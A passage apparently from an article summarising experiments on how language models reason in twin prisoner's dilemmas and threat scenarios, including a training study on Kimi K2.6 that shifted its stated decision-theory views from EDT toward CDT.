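| GPT 5.4 mini | Stayed at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

To explain the common pattern, Kundu and colleagues suppose that if one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps her current strategy. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, two players who both defect get 0 each. If one of them switches to cooperating, her expected payoff is *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 50%. Setting *b* to 0 gives the standard game theory assumption that each player changes strategy alone, while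 setting it to 1 makes the players exact copies, who should do whatever is best for both.

The models' written reasoning partly fits this account. The models nearly always justified their choices by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the common good. As the score rose, more of them argued that similar players would choose alike. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100%, as a causal agent would. Cuhel and colleagues also found that a model cooperates as much with a stranger whose choices match its own as with a copy of itself, so cooperation depends on the correlation rather than on shared identity.

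But some of this cooperation had little to do with evidence. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they learned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that came from random noise. Several models cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities, although the information was equivalent. An agent that carefully worked out how much the other player's choice depended on its own wouldn't respond in these ways.

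Kimi K2.6 gives the best evidence on whether stated views match behaviour. Before training, it usually rejected CDT when asked, and in the game with similarity scores it cooperated with players who were similar enough. After training that rewarded defection against its twin, its likelihood of naming CDT as the correct theory was 3.4 times as high. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Training the model to act differently therefore also changed the views it stated, even in abstract discussion. The experimenters chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

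But Kimi's answers after training weren't entirely consistent. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it came to agree with LessWrong that cooperation is rational. A model's answer to one question about decision theory is therefore a poor guide to its answer to another, and an even poorer guide to its behaviour.

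There is less evidence about threats, and it comes from older models. In preliminary trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. In one pointless threat, someone says they will spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the victim suspends a campaign. The researchers suspect that models have read very few stories in which a threat is pointless, because when a character in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves, the other character usually has some reason to mind.

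They rewrote their prompts so that the models would sometimes give in to real threats and would ignore pointless ones. An updateless agent would pay a blackmailer who makes too many mistakes or who would have threatened it anyway, so a model that never gives in is not an updateless agent, though it may look like one. In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. The model is told what spreading the rumours would cost the company, but not whether the company predicted the owner's answer. A refusal could therefore come from stubbornness or a general dislike of fraud as easily as from a policy for dealing with predictors.
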